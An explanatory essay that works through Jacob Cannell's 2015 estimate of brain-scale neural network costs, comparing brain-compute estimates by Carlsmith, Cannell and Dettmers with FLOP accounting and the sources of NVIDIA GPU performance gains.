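# GPU Progress, Software Speedups and the Cost of Brain-Scale Neural Networks

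## The 2015 argument and the quantities behind it

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by multiplying and adding very large sets of numbers. The cost of building and using one depends on how many of these operations it needs and how many a dollar of computing equipment can perform. Researchers often compare a network's adjustable numbers to the connections between neurons in a brain, which raises the question of when somebody will be able to afford a network as large as the brain.

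In June 2015, at the end of a long essay on how the brain learns, Jacob Cannell argued that a single large organisation might soon be able to build a brain-sized neural network. Cannell, who was working on faster software for neural networks, wrote that the chips that run them could still get better and that software was improving faster than the chips. His argument takes up only a few lines and relies on quantities that engineers still use to estimate what a network will cost.

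### What a GPU does

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer below it, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the results. These weights are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. A parameter is roughly like a synapse, the connection between two biological neurons, because it sets how strongly one neuron affects another.

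Running a network means passing an input through the layers while the weights stay fixed. To find good weights, a training program passes an example through the network, measures the error in the output, works out how a small change in each weight would affect that error, adjusts the weights slightly, and moves on to the next example.

Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most multiplications within a layer can run at the same time. This suits graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed to draw images for video games, a job that also involves many small calculations that can run in parallel. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* uses the example of the A100, a data-centre chip with 108 processors and 80 gigabytes of attached memory. The chip fetches the weights from this memory, multiplies them by the inputs, and writes the results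 back.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A FLOP count measures how much work a job takes, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip works. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in computing, makes the same distinction, but many writers use "FLOPS" for either.

Chip makers advertise a theoretical peak speed, which they calculate from the chip's specifications. Each of the A100's 108 processors can do about 1,000 multiply-adds on 16-bit numbers per clock tick, and the clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so the peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s. The peak also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. For the newer H100, NVIDIA gives 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones.

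No real program keeps every arithmetic unit busy all the time. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a program uses, and Google introduced the standard version of the measure in a paper on its PaLM language model. It divides the observed speed, for example in words processed per second, by the speed the same machines would reach if they ran at their peak throughout. It counts only arithmetic that the network requires, so it excludes the extra work when a training program recalculates intermediate results to save memory, as Lockwood points out in his notes on the measure. He also records that the training of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, reached 38 to 43% utilisation. Utilisation is lower when a finished model writes text, according to SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization*, because the chip then spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

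The last basic quantity is price-performance, the peak FLOP/s that one dollar of hardware buys. For April 2015, shortly before Cannell's essay, AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) gives a lowest price of about $3 per billion FLOP/s, or about 330 million FLOP/s per dollar. This figure is rough, and AI Impacts warns that other hardware records from those years imply substantially lower prices, a discrepancy it had not resolved.

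### Counting the operations

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a model processes one token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is about 2 FLOP per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out this rule for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, together with a second rule for training:

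training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 consists of 2 for the forward pass, in which the token goes through the network, and 4 for the backward pass, in which the program traces the error back through the layers. The backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic because, as *CWM* (2025) explains in deriving the same rule, the program has to do two calculations at each layer. One finds how the error would change if the weights changed, which the program uses to adjust them. The other finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the program uses to adjust the weights in the layer below. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size, still uses the factor of 6.

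A network with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 billion FLOP to process a token and 2 trillion to process a text of 1,000 tokens. Training it on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single A100 would need four and a half days at its 16-bit peak, or about eleven at 40% utilisation.

The same calculation works at the largest scales. Meta trained the biggest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, and the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Scaling laws*, a course chapter that discusses the model, gives the same total, but the agreement proves little if the published total came from the rule. A better check is a count that includes the operations the rule leaves out. NVIDIA counts 3.94 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 15% more than the 3.4 × 10¹⁵ the rule gives. That is close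 enough for estimates of cost.

The rule mainly omits attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others in the text. The arithmetic this takes per token grows with the length of the text. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, calculates that attention takes more arithmetic than everything else only when the number of tokens in the text exceeds eight times the network's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside it. For a width of about 8,000, that is about 64,000 tokens.

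Sparse networks need a different correction. In the usual kind, a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so it doesn't use most of the parameters. Engineers therefore put only the active parameters into the formula, as in *MFU*, the Kempner Institute's documentation of a training program.

In other kinds of network, a single weight can account for far more than 2 FLOP per input. An image-recognition network, for example, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) found that the forward pass took 149 FLOP per parameter for each training example in a translation network, which reuses its weights along the sentence, and 1,111 in ResNets, a common family of image networks. At 2 FLOP per use, each ResNet weight is used more than 500 times per picture on average. A network can therefore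 have far more connections than stored weights, and in 2015, when image networks were among the field's main successes, a count of "synapses" could mean either.

### Cannell's three claims

Cannell argues in his essay that most of what the adult human mind does is learned, and that the brain is a general learning machine with fairly little built in. If so, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, might arrive around when people can build and train artificial networks with computing power similar to the brain's. He measured that power "very roughly" by the numbers of neurons and synapses. He ends the essay by saying how soon that might happen.

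He wrote that existing software could already train and run networks of about 10 million neurons and 10 billion "compressed/shared" synapses on a single GPU, which suggested to him that the goal "could soon be within the reach of a large organization". He added that Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) "still has some steam left" for GPUs. Finally, he wrote that advances in software were improving "simulation performance" faster than hardware was.

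Cannell used "simulation" to mean running an artificial neural network on a GPU. The word is misleading for readers who know neuroscience, where it usually means a program that imitates living neurons and the electrical pulses between them. His "synapses" are the artificial network's connections, and better simulation performance means that the same GPU processes more of them each second.

In the discussion that followed the essay, one reader divided 150 trillion synapses in the brain (Cannell's essay has about 100 trillion) by 10 billion per GPU, got 15,000 GPUs, and asked why Cannell had earlier said 1,000. Cannell replied that an artificial network would not have to copy the brain's circuits, because biological synapses are redundant, noisy and imprecise. Neurons are also slow, so the brain needs wide circuits that finish in few steps, whereas a chip with a fast clock can reach the same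 result with a smaller circuit and more steps. He guessed that with very efficient future technology, matching the brain would take far less than 10¹⁵ operations per second (which he equated with 1,000 GPUs), and perhaps as little as 10¹³.

NVIDIA promised that its next generation of GPUs would be ten times better for neural networks. Cannell thought a factor of four was reasonable, with two from a new design and manufacturing process and another two from 16-bit arithmetic.

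### The formula

Cannell called his own figure of 10 billion synapses per GPU a gross oversimplification, because it says nothing about how fast the network runs or how many copies of it run at once. In its place he proposed a formula:

B × FLOP/s = M × F × N

N is the number of synapses in the network, F is how many times a second each copy updates all of them, and M is the number of copies running together, so the right-hand side is the total number of synapse updates per second. On the left, FLOP/s is the speed of the hardware, and B is the efficiency of the software, measured in synapse updates per operation the hardware could perform.

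His example was a high-end GPU of the time, which he took to deliver 1 trillion FLOP/s. It could run 100 copies of a 1-billion-synapse network at 10 updates per second (10 Hz), for a total of 1 trillion synapse updates per second, so B is about 1. A single copy on the same GPU would reach only about 50 Hz, rather than the 1,000 Hz that simple division would suggest, because the chip would spend most of its time fetching weights from memory. That is 50 billion updates per second, which lowers B to about 0.05.

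B depends on both how busy the chip is and how much work the software needs for each connection. Utilisation covers only the first and can never pass 100%. Cannell believed that B was roughly doubling every year and put no ceiling on it. It could keep rising if software needed less and less work per connection. If each update takes a full multiplication and addition, the 2-FLOP rule limits B to 0.5 even on a chip that is never idle. A value of 1 therefore implies either a looser count, with one operation per synapse, or software that avoids some of the arithmetic.

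The formula also shows how Cannell scaled his estimate from one GPU to a brain. With perfect cooperation, 1,000 GPUs could run 100 copies of a 1-trillion-synapse network at 10 Hz. He considered a network of that size and speed "borderline plausible" as a match for the brain and thought 10 trillion synapses at 100 Hz more realistic. A hundred copies of the larger network would need 100,000 GPUs, more than the biggest supercomputers of 2015 contained and probably, he conceded, more than anyone could then make work together efficiently. Some further progress in both software and hardware would have to come first. The total averages 1,000 GPUs per brain, and he stressed that his earlier figure held only as an average of this kind.

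Finding a working design would cost more than running the finished network. Cannell guessed that researchers might have to train and test a million candidates, each for ten years of simulated life. He assumed that each simulated year would take ten GPU-years, which fits the smaller of his two networks, and that a GPU-year would cost $1,000. The total was 100 million GPU-years, or about $100 billion. For the larger network, it would be $10 trillion.

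### From operations to dollars

Cannell's formula deals in speeds. Getting from a speed to a price takes one more step, which starts from an equation that EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, uses for planning training runs: the operations in a run equal the number of GPUs, times the FLOP/s that each one really achieves, times the duration in seconds. The speed achieved is the peak multiplied by utilisation. As for the money, a run that occupies a GPU for a tenth of its working life should bear a tenth of its purchase price. Putting these together, the number of GPUs and the length of the run cancel out, and what remains is:

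cost = operations needed ÷ (operations per second per dollar × utilisation × hardware lifetime)

The 1-billion-parameter network from the earlier example needed 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train. At the AI Impacts price, hardware with a peak of 1 trillion FLOP/s cost about $3,000 in 2015. If it lasts three years, that is $1,000 a year, the same as Cannell's figure for a GPU-year, based on gaming cards in a purpose-built data centre. At 40% utilisation, the training run would take nine and a half GPU-years and cost about $9,500. Failed runs would add to this, as would electricity, buildings and salaries if the hardware price does not already include them.

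Each of Cannell's claims concerns a different part of this equation. Better GPUs raise the operations per second that a dollar buys. The size of the brain, and how closely a network has to match it, determines the operations needed. Software that runs a given network with less waiting raises utilisation, and software that skips unnecessary arithmetic lowers the operations needed. Both are gains in execution efficiency, and B would include both. A better network design or training method can also reach the same ability with fewer operations. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which B does not include because B measures only how fast software runs a given network.

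## How large a brain-scale network is

The price of a brain-scale network depends on how much arithmetic it needs, which people estimate in three ways. They count the brain's connections and assume the network needs as many parameters. They estimate how many operations per second would do the brain's work, which bears on the cost of running a network. Or they add up those operations over the years a person spends learning, which bears on the cost of training one. The results differ so much that a network can be larger than the brain on one measure and a hundred times smaller on another.

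### Three measures

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which many writers round to 100 billion. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) found that most estimates put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. That makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections. The count is uncertain partly because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

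To get from connections to operations, one needs to know how often the connections do anything. Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it pushes the receiving neuron towards firing or away from it, and on the simplest view a synapse that receives no spike has nothing to compute. The estimate is therefore a product:

operations per second = synapses × average firing rate × operations per spike at a synapse

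With 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second and one operation per spike, the answer is 10¹⁴ operations per second.

The lifetime measure multiplies this rate by the time a person has had to learn. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to 10²⁴ operations. Choosing 20 or 60 years instead changes the total by less than a factor of two, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the rate. The total leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn. Cannell considers this omission small because he thinks little is built in, but for someone who thinks evolution did much of the learning, 10²⁴ is far too low an estimate of the computation needed for training.

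### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods, none of which gives the smallest number that would work. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need fewer.

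The method he trusts most is based on the brain's mechanisms and uses the product above. He puts the average firing rate at 0.1 to 1 spike per second, well below the 10 or 100 that many earlier estimates used. His main reason is the energy each spike uses. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's own estimate for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was 0.16 spikes per second. Recordings from living brains may suggest higher rates because they tend to pick up the most active cells.

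Simulating a spike at a synapse could take as little as one operation. Because spikes are all-or-nothing events, a program can add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's running total without multiplying anything. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations to cover complications, such as the way a spike's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds. Multiplying the low ends of the ranges together gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ends gives 10¹⁷. He separately allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, which for 10¹¹ neurons also comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The arithmetic needed for learning is harder to estimate, but he argues that many of the processes involved are slow and may therefore need less than the signals themselves.

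The other three methods serve mainly as checks. Carlsmith's summary of the report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the numbers. One check starts with the computation needed to roughly do the job of one part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10⁹ operations per picture, or 10¹⁰ per second at the ten pictures per second that people can manage. If it does the work of 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the whole brain, and would need 100 times more arithmetic to match human sight, the whole brain comes to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these percentages "very made-up". Networks that predict the signals leaving the retina lead to higher totals, from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, though he is very unsure how such networks would scale to a full retina.

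Another check uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. The brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. This isn't a strict ceiling, because the brain need not work through operations like a chip's. The last method compares how fast brains and supercomputers move information. AI Impacts used it to reach an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith had not vetted.

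He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. Later work often starts from his figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts it, so it is not independent evidence for it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, with a factor of ten either way, and treats it as a rough unit. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher range, from about 9 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁸. The top figure is based on 64-bit numbers and a brain that holds 7.5 exabytes of information, more than ten thousand times what 10¹⁵ synapses would hold at 5 bits each.

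### Why Cannell is lower and Dettmers higher

Cannell defended a low estimate in an online discussion. He multiplied 100 trillion synapses by an average of 0.25 spikes per second to get 25 trillion events per second. He added that most synapses are small and pass on a spike only about 25 to 30% of the time, which leaves fewer than 10 trillion operations per second. These operations also need little precision, 4 bits or less for an average synapse. Low precision reduces the computing resources each operation needs on a chip that can handle short numbers, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations.

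The table compares his assumptions with the range from Carlsmith's main method. The middle row shows the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell | 10¹⁴ | 0.25 | about 0.3 | about 7 × 10¹² |
| Low end of range | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Middle of range | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3 | 10 | about 10¹⁵ |
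| High end of range | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

The two men nearly agree about firing rates. Most of the gap comes from how many operations they count per spike, because Cannell counts none when a synapse fails to pass a spike on and only one when it succeeds. In a later essay on the brain's efficiency, he removed most of this difference by counting up to ten operations per spike. With 200 trillion synapses and 0.5 spikes per second, his total was 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

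All of these figures also assume that software can skip silent synapses. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, however rarely the neurons fired. Cannell's plan for GPUs in 2015 didn't skip silent synapses. His more realistic case, 10 trillion synapses updated 100 times a second, comes to 10¹⁵ updates per second, so 10¹³ is the wrong figure for the machines he had in mind.

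Tim Dettmers, a researcher who works on making neural networks cheaper to run, published a far higher estimate in 2015 of about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. The estimate is high because of how he modeled dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its signals, and not because of the number of connections, since he assumed only about 10 trillion synapses. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, so signals interact inside a branch before they reach the cell body. Dettmers concluded that a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network, which slides a set of weights across an image, and he estimated its computation on that basis. He assigned about 1,000 dendrites and 100,000 synapses to each of the large Purkinje cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and the cerebellum accounts for almost all of his total. His estimate averages 12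 billion FLOP/s for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, while Carlsmith allowed at most 1 million per neuron for firing decisions. Dettmers considered his estimate a lower bound because it left out learning and most of the cell's chemistry.

A 2020 experiment gives this view some support. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. When they removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ for a whole brain. He doesn't give the result much weight, because a smaller network might do the same job. He also points out that a system can be hard to predict without being able to compute much, as when a supercomputer is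 used to predict a hurricane.

One argument against high estimates is that dendrites branch like a tree, so the places where signals can interact cannot outnumber the inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron that simply adds up 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 operations, and the same neuron with ten separately processing branches takes 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the number of operations would rise only about elevenfold. This assumes the program handles every input at every time step. If it handles inputs only when spikes arrive but has to update the branches every millisecond, a hundred branches could multiply the number of operations by a hundred.

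Cannell raised a different objection by applying the same reasoning to a GPU. A chip with 8 billion transistors switching a billion times a second performs more than 10¹⁹ elementary logic operations per second, yet it delivers fewer than 10¹³ FLOP/s of useful arithmetic. Simulating a device in detail can therefore take a million times more computation than doing the device's job. This is a good reason to doubt that every interaction in a dendrite needs copying, but it doesn't show how many do. Engineers know which of a chip's signals matter because they designed it, but nobody knows this for a neuron. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) still lists as unresolved the question of which biological details a faithful copy of a brain would need. A network that only has to match the brain's abilities could presumably leave out more.

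### Whether a parameter is worth a synapse

Counting connections avoids these disputes but raises another, because it treats one parameter as equal to one synapse. One way to test this is to compare how much information each can store. Carlsmith reports findings that range from a fraction of a bit per synapse to at least 4.7 bits, the figure from a 2015 study by Thomas Bartol and colleagues. A 16-bit parameter has room for three synapses at 4.7 bits each, but trained networks can run with far fewer bits per parameter. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that a compressed version of that language model, which has a trillion parameters, takes up about 610 gigabytes, or just under 5 bits per parameter. The one-to-one comparison is therefore reasonable in terms of storage, although the space a parameter takes up doesn't show much about how much useful information it holds.

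Artificial networks have an advantage over the brain because they can reuse weights. The image networks described earlier use each weight more than 500 times per picture, whereas a brain needs another set of synapses to detect an edge in another part of the visual field. If everything in the brain allowed as much sharing as vision does, 10¹⁴ connections would shrink to about 2 × 10¹¹ stored weights, and Cannell thought that compression by a factor of 1,000 or more was possible. Sharing saves memory but not arithmetic, since each use of a weight still takes an operation or two. It also gives language models less of an advantage, because a person hears every word of a sentence with the same synapses, much as a model applies the same weights to every token.

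Cannell also expected a chip's speed to let it manage with a smaller circuit than the brain's. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times. A person recognises an object within roughly a fifth of a second, which leaves neurons time for at most 200 sequential steps, and probably far fewer.

Exchanging size for speed works better for calculation than for knowledge, because facts take up space however fast the clock runs. Cannell argued in a later essay that, for a given supply of energy, a large memory with a slow clock is more powerful than a small memory with a fast one. He noted that a single GPU of 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized circuit at the brain's speed but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each takes 59 terabytes, or about 740 chips with 80 gigabytes each.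 Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between chips, rather than arithmetic, now limit simulations of mammal brains.

### Where existing networks stand

In October 2026 the French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, a sparse network with one trillion parameters (Tech.eu, *Mistral unveils le Chonk*, 2026). Gerke reports about 49 billion active parameters in *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor*, while Lautier, who describes the later full release, reports 52 billion. NVIDIA lists 675 billion total parameters and 41 billion active ones for its predecessor, Mistral Large 3. Larger networks may well be in use, since several leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models.

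A trillion parameters is 1% of the brain's connections at the low count and 0.1% at the high one. Large 4 uses about 5% of its parameters for each token, and most of the brain is also idle at any moment. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second, 1 to 10% of synapses receive a spike in a tenth of a second. It is therefore unfair to compare only the active parameters, about 0.05% of the low count, with all of the brain's connections.

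A single copy of Large 4 is even smaller when measured in operations per second. It needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, at 2 FLOP per active parameter. Writing ten tokens a second therefore takes 10¹² FLOP/s, which is a thousandth of Carlsmith's central figure and below even Cannell's lowest. Chip speed does not limit this figure, since one H100 has a 16-bit peak of almost exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

At the central rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, large networks have already passed the brain on the lifetime measure. Training the biggest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 lifetimes at that rate. Across Carlsmith's range of rates, the figure runs from about a third of a lifetime to 3,800 lifetimes, and at Dettmers's rate it is less than 1/20,000 of a lifetime. Training a network with as many parameters as the brain has connections, about 10¹⁴, would take far more operations. If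 the network used every parameter for every token and learned from the same text as Llama 3, the training rule gives 9.4 × 10²⁷ operations, or more than 9,000 lifetimes at the central rate.

Researchers have shown that a machine can hold a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. In 2022 a Chinese team presented BaGuaLu, a system for training sparse networks on a Sunway supercomputer. They reported training runs with 14.5 trillion parameters and said that the system could handle 174 trillion. These tests of size and speed showed that the machine could store and adjust that many weights, but they fell far short of training such a network on enough data to find out what it can do.

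Ability also doesn't closely follow size in finished models. Mistral reports that Large 4 succeeded on 59.9% of the tasks in Automationbench, a test of multi-step work, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. Large 4 has about 50% more parameters in total and about 20% more active for each token. Gerke notes that Mistral's scores still need independent tests.

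## Where GPU performance gains have come from

Cannell expected GPUs to keep improving because Moore's law still had "some steam left" for them. The peak 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's best data-centre chip rose about a hundredfold between 2016 and 2025. Smaller transistors account for only part of this increase. NVIDIA also made its chips bigger, let them draw more power, added circuits that only multiply matrices, and used fewer bits for the numbers those circuits process.

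Larger chips and shorter numbers affect a buyer's costs differently. A chip with twice the area can do twice the work, but it costs more to make and run. Using half as many bits for each number raises the speed without a larger chip, as long as the network still works at the lower precision.

### Smaller transistors, larger chips and more power

Smaller transistors let a manufacturer fit more arithmetic units into the same area. For decades, they also used less power, so a chip could hold more of them and run them faster without getting hotter. This effect is known as Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who co-wrote a 1974 paper on it. It faded as chips reached physical limits, including the heat they could tolerate, as Merritt explains in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on NVIDIA's blog.

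In his talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist Dally (2023) credits better manufacturing with only a 2.5-fold gain over ten years, or about 10% a year. In that time, the company moved from a 28-nanometre manufacturing process to a 5-nanometre one.

Another way to get more transistors is to make the chip bigger. The machines that print chips project a pattern through a mask, which limits the area they can print in one exposure. NVIDIA's chips often come close to this limit, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), a study from MIT. In its Blackwell generation of 2024, NVIDIA built a GPU larger than the limit allows for one piece of silicon, or die, by joining two. Some of its older boards also had two dies, but a fairly slow switch connected them. Blackwell's link carries 10 terabytes per second,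 and the two dies work as a single GPU.

Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, so NVIDIA includes spare cores. It can then switch off faulty cores and still sell the chip. The full design behind the H100 has 18,432 cores for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, while the products on sale use 16,896 or 14,592 of them.

Chips also draw more power than they used to. NVIDIA's best data-centre chip of 2007 was rated at 171 watts, and its best of 2025 at 1,100 watts. More power lets a chip keep more units running at once, but the owner has to pay for the electricity and cooling.

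### Matrix units

An ordinary GPU core does one multiply-add per clock tick. First, the chip has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally estimates that these steps use 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by a 16-bit multiply-add.

Matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, spread this overhead over many operations. The first, in the V100 of 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 blocks of numbers and added a third block to the result. Each of the 16 numbers in the result took four multiply-adds, so one unit did 64 per clock cycle. With matrix instructions, Dally puts the overhead at 22% of the energy of the arithmetic for 16-bit numbers and 16% for 8-bit numbers. Total energy per 16-bit multiply-add falls about 17-fold, which matters because heat limits the chip's speed.

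Dally's chart shows peak speed jumping from 21 trillion operations per second for the P100 of 2016 to 125 trillion for the V100 a year later. Neural networks benefit because almost all of their work is multiplying matrices, but programs that do other kinds of arithmetic gain little.

Matrix units also take up chip space that other circuits could use. NVIDIA has cut back on 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientific programs need but neural networks don't. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in 2025 AMD's best chip was 63 times faster than NVIDIA's at 64-bit arithmetic.

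### Shorter numbers

A circuit that multiplies numbers with half as many bits needs roughly a quarter of the parts. The same scaling appears in long multiplication by hand, where multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit products and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16.

Dally's figures are close to this. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules, about 16 times as much as multiplying two 8-bit ones, and needs a circuit about 12 times as large. The energy of an addition falls only in rough proportion to the length of the numbers. For numbers with a fractional part, going from 32 to 16 bits cuts the energy of a multiplication from 3.7 to 1.1 picojoules.

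Short numbers also take less energy and time to move. Reading a 32-bit number from off-chip memory takes 640 picojoules, more than 170 times the energy of multiplying it. A 16-bit number is half the size, so the same memory bandwidth delivers twice as many weights per second.

In finished chips, halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the peak speed. The A100's peak is 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit numbers, according to Dally's slides from an earlier talk, hosted by the computing society ACM.

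A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so most weights have to be rounded a long way. One remedy is to store a separate scale factor for every 16 to 64 numbers. The 16 possible values then only have to cover the range of that group, which makes the rounding errors smaller.

Matrix units and short number formats usually appear in the same chips, so it is hard to measure their effects separately. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared each chip's speed on matrix units with its speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. On average, the chips were about 8 times faster with 16-bit numbers, 13 times faster with 8-bit numbers and 18 times faster with 4-bit numbers. Ordinary 32-bit speed was doubling every 2.3 years, so the 16-bit gain alone equaled about seven years of progress at that rate.

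Cannell's guess that the next generation of GPUs would bring a fourfold gain was not far off. The P100 of 2016 had about 3.1 times the peak arithmetic performance of the M40, its predecessor on Dally's chart. If 16-bit arithmetic accounted for a factor of two, everything else accounted for a factor of about 1.6. NVIDIA's promise of a tenfold gain was much further off by this measure, although peak arithmetic is only one part of a chip's performance.

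### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally's 2023 talk divides a thousandfold gain in the speed of a single NVIDIA chip into four factors. It compares the K20X of 2012, with 3.94 trillion 32-bit operations per second, to the H100, with 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, a Blackwell chip with a peak of 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second.

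| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 32 |
| Matrix units and other complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Larger silicon area | not listed | 2 |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Dally rounds the later total to 5,000. "Skipping zeros" refers to a feature that NVIDIA introduced in 2020. If at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the chip can skip those multiplications and work up to twice as fast. Developers have to prune a network to fit this pattern, and many programs can't use the feature. Without the feature, the H100's 8-bit peak is the 1,979 trillion given earlier.

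This is a vendor's account of its own products, and it compares 32-bit arithmetic at the start with much shorter numbers at the end. The split is also open to question. According to Epoch AI, the H100 is about 15 times faster with 16-bit matrix arithmetic than with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which puts its ordinary speed at about 66 trillion FLOP/s. That is 17 times the K20X. The same thousandfold gain can therefore be divided as follows:

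17 (ordinary 32-bit speed) × 15 (16-bit matrix units) × 2 (8-bit numbers) × 2 (skipping zeros) ≈ 1,000

Short numbers and matrix units cannot explain the 17-fold gain in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which uses neither. Dally credits the manufacturing process with only a factor of 2.5, so the remaining factor of about 7 must come from bigger chips, more power and better design. His first list has no entry for any of these, but his large factors for short numbers and complex instructions probably include some of their effect. More power clearly contributed, because his 2024 slides show a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency. That is a quarter of the gain in speed, which implies that the newest chip draws about four times as much power as the K20X.

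Under both ways of dividing the gain, most of it comes from features that help neural networks in particular. For a program that used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic throughout the decade, chips became 17 times faster, doubling in speed about every two and a half years.

### Growth across 102 chips

A comparison of two chips depends heavily on which two somebody picks. Del Sozzo and colleagues instead collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. For each quantity, they fitted a straight line to its logarithm over time, which assumes that it grows by a constant percentage each year. If the slope of the line is β, then:

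annual growth = e^β − 1

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ β

For the 16-bit speed of the best chips, β is about 0.52, which means speed grew by 68.7% a year and doubled every 1.3 years. Each year's best chip is the one with the highest average peak speed across 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, among those with a known price. Chips made before 2016 had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, so the study uses their 32-bit speed. It counts matrix units from the year they appeared. The rates below exclude the gain from skipping zeros.

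| Quantity | Best chip of each year | All chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| Memory size | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Launch price | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| Power rating | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 55.4% | about 55% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | about 37.5% | 40.8% |

For the best chips, growth in speed per dollar is growth in speed divided by growth in price, or 1.687 ÷ 1.227. The speed of the best chip doubled every 1.3 years, but because prices also rose, speed per dollar doubled only about every 2.2 years. That is close to the traditional pace of Moore's law, even though much of the gain came from other sources.

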